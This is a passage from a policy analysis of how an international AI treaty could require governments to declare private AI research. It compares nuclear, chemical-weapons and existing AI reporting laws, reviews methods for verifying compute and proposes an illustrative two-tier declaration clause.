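Each form took about six hours, so the 43 research forms took about 258 hours. All the protocol's forms together took 920 hours, far below the 3,357 a year that the bureau originally expected.

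The binding duty therefore produced a single private entry. Perhaps only one private project in the United States fell under the three subjects that year, but some companies may have overlooked or ignored the rule. The bureau had little to check the number against because no other agency collected information on privately funded research of this kind.

The proportions would be reversed in AI, where companies do most of the frontier work. The American experience is therefore better evidence of how burdensome a reporting form is than of how private developers would behave if they had a lot to report.

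The supporting statement also describes how the system protects secrets. The public cannot obtain companies' reports through freedom of information requests, and the United States can reject individual inspectors. Before a visit, officials can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join an inspection of a private site, so companies need not worry that letting in the IAEA will lead to unrelated fines.

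When the bureau invited public comments on the forms in August 2023, nobody sent any. AI developers would probably have more to say.

### How other treaties treat private firms

The Council of Europe's AI convention also treats public and private work differently. Its rules bind public authorities and private bodies that act on their behalf. When a government joins, it states whether it will apply these rules to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change that choice later.

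This flexibility made it easier for countries with different legal systems to agree, but it gives other governments little assurance. Two members could both comply while one regulated its companies closely and the other relied on voluntary guidance. The convention also exempts most research on systems not yet in use, so even a government that chose the stricter option would not have to cover a company's unreleased models.

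Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governments must declare any plant that makes more than a set amount of a listed chemical, whoever funds or owns it. For the chemicals with the widest industrial use, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year. Inspectors make routine visits to private plants, and every member must pass laws that bind its companies. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that did this as a precedent for binding AI companies.

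The convention is less helpful as a model for research because its declaration rules depend mostly on quantities. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research or medicine does not have to declare them. The lists can also be out of date. Members added the Novichok nerve agents only after an attack with one in England in 2018, decades after Soviet chemists developed them. Using these agents as weapons was always illegal, but before they were listed, a plant making them had no specific duty to declare them.

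An AI treaty based only on training compute would have the same two problems.

### Laws triggered by compute or revenue

Three AI laws already place reporting duties on private developers regardless of who pays for their work:

| Law | Trigger | Main reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | Duty applies since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
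| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, serious incidents, summaries of risks from models used inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

These laws show that governments can require AI companies to report without first proving any link to the state, and that a threshold keeps the number of reporting companies small. But they aim to manage the risks of particular models, so none requires a company to describe its search for better training methods.

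The European duty comes closest to a declaration of training runs, because a developer must give notice as soon as it knows a model will pass the threshold. But the Act exempts research on models before they go on the market, so a large experiment that never becomes a product can stay private. California's law reaches further inside companies by requiring the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which can include unreleased models. From these, officials would learn that a model might be dangerous, but not necessarily how the company had made it more capable.

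Revenue is a poor trigger for a treaty about research because it is a weak sign of how advanced a firm's research is. A new company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before it had sold anything, and California's extra duties for high-revenue developers would not apply to it. Revenue works better as a way of sparing small firms from paperwork.

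The American laws also send information to the wrong government for treaty purposes, because California would hold the reports but the federal government would have to make the declaration. A federal rule once required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Congress could also limit the state laws. The United States would therefore need a federal law before it could promise other countries much about its private developers.

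### What AI treaty proposals would require

Most proposals for AI treaties give little weight to who pays for research. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts with national rules. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run and, later, submit a risk assessment or get approval. An international agency would then check that each country enforces its rules.

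The main incentive in Belfield's proposal is access to chips. A company that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run, and under a related agreement, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Governments would therefore have strong leverage over private developers, of a kind that the nuclear second tier lacks.

The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many small sites. The plan also concentrates on the five to ten largest companies, so a small firm with an important new method would not have to notify anyone.

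#### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a much stricter draft in November 2025. It would require each government to control "any entity within its jurisdiction", so a company that receives no public money would have the same duties as a national laboratory.

Besides banning runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, Article IV stops anyone from training an existing model further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a new run would go through these steps:

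1. Before the run begins, the government reports it to a new technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. Both countries' inspectors approve the run in writing, or refuse.
4. The technical body may monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

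Article VIII covers research that could make these limits ineffective: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in making or designing AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as "prohibited" or "controlled". Nobody could carry out prohibited research, and governments could not support it by funding, teaching or publishing it. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the body for review.

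The controlled category in effect creates a duty to declare private research, however little compute it uses. The category includes research because the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone.

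Under Article IX, each government would set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in nearby fields and penalises forbidden work. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. To check on one another, the United States and China would:

- interview people who have worked on restricted subjects, or who work on similar ones now
- keep track of where those people are employed
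- place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including former AI companies

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. Interviewing a few hundred people is feasible. But they also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and acknowledge that a handful of researchers working on a new approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

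The rules for challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspected secret site, have another weakness. The draft requires consensus within an executive council that would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

These measures suit a treaty that bans dangerous work but are excessive for one that only requires declarations. Few American companies would willingly show their training code to Chinese inspectors, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A duty to declare private research could be an early stage.

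### Checking what companies declare

Two studies of verification suggest that inspectors could check some parts of a declaration much better than others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of chips are accurate, and that there are no large undeclared ones. The study proposes six largely independent ways of doing this:

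| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they have been used for | Someone could tamper with them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other signals, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
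| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

The three methods that rely on people need little preparation, while those that rely on equipment need years of development. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which covers frontier training runs but leaves out most experiments on new methods.

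*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of every job its chips have done. To check the register, inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre had just enough chip time for the example training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and inspectors could account for 95% of it. The remaining 5% would be 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, far too little for another such run but enough for about 500 projects of 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the size of the experiments behind a typical new method. Inspectors could therefore confirm a company's compute totals without learning whether it had left an important discovery out of its declaration.

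Scher and Thiergart focus on governments that play a major role in AI development and may try to cheat. With private research, a company could also deceive its own government. The government would then unknowingly omit a project from its declaration, and a treaty would have to settle whether that counted as a breach by the state.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Private research it covers | Burden | Secrecy | Outside checks |
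|---|---|---|---|---|
| American second tier | Three nuclear subjects, at any scale | About six hours a form | General descriptions, kept confidential | Visits to resolve a question |
| Council of Europe convention | Whatever each government chooses, with most unreleased systems exempt | Light | Little project information leaves the country | Governments report to one another |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mostly production above set amounts | Yearly reports from industry | Confidential declarations | Routine inspections |
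| EU, California and New York laws | Large training runs or the models they produce | Falls on a few large developers | Some reports are public | National or state regulators only |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | All but the smallest training runs, and listed research at any scale | Very heavy | Foreign inspectors see code and data | Chip monitoring, interviews and auditors |

The main conflict is between coverage and secrecy. If each company declares only its compute totals, a treaty body can check them against the chips but learns nothing about methods. Collecting detailed accounts of methods would make the treaty body a prime target for theft. The American nuclear form is a reasonable compromise, since it identifies a project without explaining how the work is done.

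The burden of filing declarations seems to matter less than companies would claim. Six hours per form is negligible for a developer with billions of dollars to spend, though not for a three-person start-up. Exempting research below a compute threshold can protect the start-up, but declarations would then miss some clever research.

The nuclear drafters made the second tier weaker because governments might not get the information. That reason is less persuasive for AI, since several governments already collect reports from the largest developers. It would be better to make both tiers binding and set a higher reporting threshold for private developers.

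### An illustrative two-tier clause

The following clause is only an illustration, and no treaty or proposal contains it:

A treaty could require each party to declare every project on a listed subject that it directly or indirectly funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf, anywhere. To cover private research, each party would also require by law that every other developer in its jurisdiction report its research on listed subjects if the developer uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for such research in a calendar year. The party would then declare what developers report. The listed subjects would be new designs, training methods and training data for general-purpose AI models, with an exemption for research that has no direct application to developing such models. Each entry would state the purpose, place, sponsors, responsible persons, dates and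 compute of a project, or of a programme of related projects, but would not need to include code, data, model parameters or results. Parties would submit or update their declarations every three months. A party could withhold the description of research that has no civilian purpose, but would have to declare the number of such projects, their total cost and their total compute.

The clause would need definitions, for instance to keep tax credits and purchases of finished products from counting as funding. The private floor of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip, which would cost roughly $2 million to rent. The floor applies to the total of a developer's listed research, so a company could not avoid the duty by splitting its work into small projects.

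Both paragraphs are binding, but they make the state responsible for different things. A state breaches its own obligation if a state-linked project is missing from its declaration, but a missing private project puts it in breach only if it had no adequate law or did not enforce the law it had.

#### A grant-funded university team

Suppose a public grant pays a university team to test a new training method, using 50,000 GPU hours (about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) on a public supercomputer. Paragraph 1 applies because the state funds the project and the paragraph sets no minimum amount of compute. The team would need perhaps six hours to complete the first entry and much less for later updates. A project studying how existing models store facts, with no application to building new ones, would be exempt.

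If a charity paid for the same experiment, the team would fall under paragraph 2, and nobody would declare it because its compute is only 7% of the floor. This gap matters because many important methods have needed even less compute. It matters less for universities, which usually publish, than for small companies that keep their results secret. Removing the floor would close the gap, but every start-up and hobbyist working on a training method would have to report.

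#### A defence contractor

Suppose a defence ministry contracts a company to do two jobs. In the first, the company connects a finished model to the ministry's logistics software. This is not a listed subject, so there is nothing to declare. In the second, it retrains the model on classified records with a new method, using 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Paragraph 1 covers this job because the company does it on the state's behalf.

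If the work has no civilian purpose, the government can withhold the description and include the project in its totals. When a government has only one such project, the totals reveal its exact cost and size. Letting governments report in broad ranges would help protect that information. If the company later used the method in a commercial model, the government would have to describe the research.

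The contract does not affect the company's other research, which stays private under paragraph 2. This avoids treating nearly the whole American industry as state-linked because of a few Pentagon awards.

#### A private frontier laboratory

If a developer with no grants, government contracts or state shareholders used about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day for research, as OpenAI could at the end of 2025, it would pass the yearly floor within an hour. Paragraph 2 would then cover all its research on the listed subjects, including the experiments that AI agents run.

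If the company described its work as 40 programmes and spent six hours on each entry every quarter, it would need 960 hours a year, or about half of one employee's time. That is slightly more time than all the American nuclear forms took in 2022, but it would be little burden for a company of this size.

The main objection would be that declarations could reveal trade secrets. An entry might state that a company was using 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year to find ways of training models on less data. Even if the entry left out the method, competitors would learn which idea the company thought was worth the money. The company would therefore prefer vague titles, and its government might willingly accept them. The treaty body would have to restrict who could read the entries, and use its right to ask questions when a description was too vague to be useful.

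Inspectors with access to chip records could compare the laboratory's declared compute with its capacity. If the declaration accounted for only 60% of the chips' research time, the inspectors could ask about the rest. They could not tell from the totals whether a programme called "training efficiency" was routine tuning or contained a discovery that would make the next model ten times cheaper to train. To find out, they would depend on interviews with employees who were willing to talk and had legal protection if they did.
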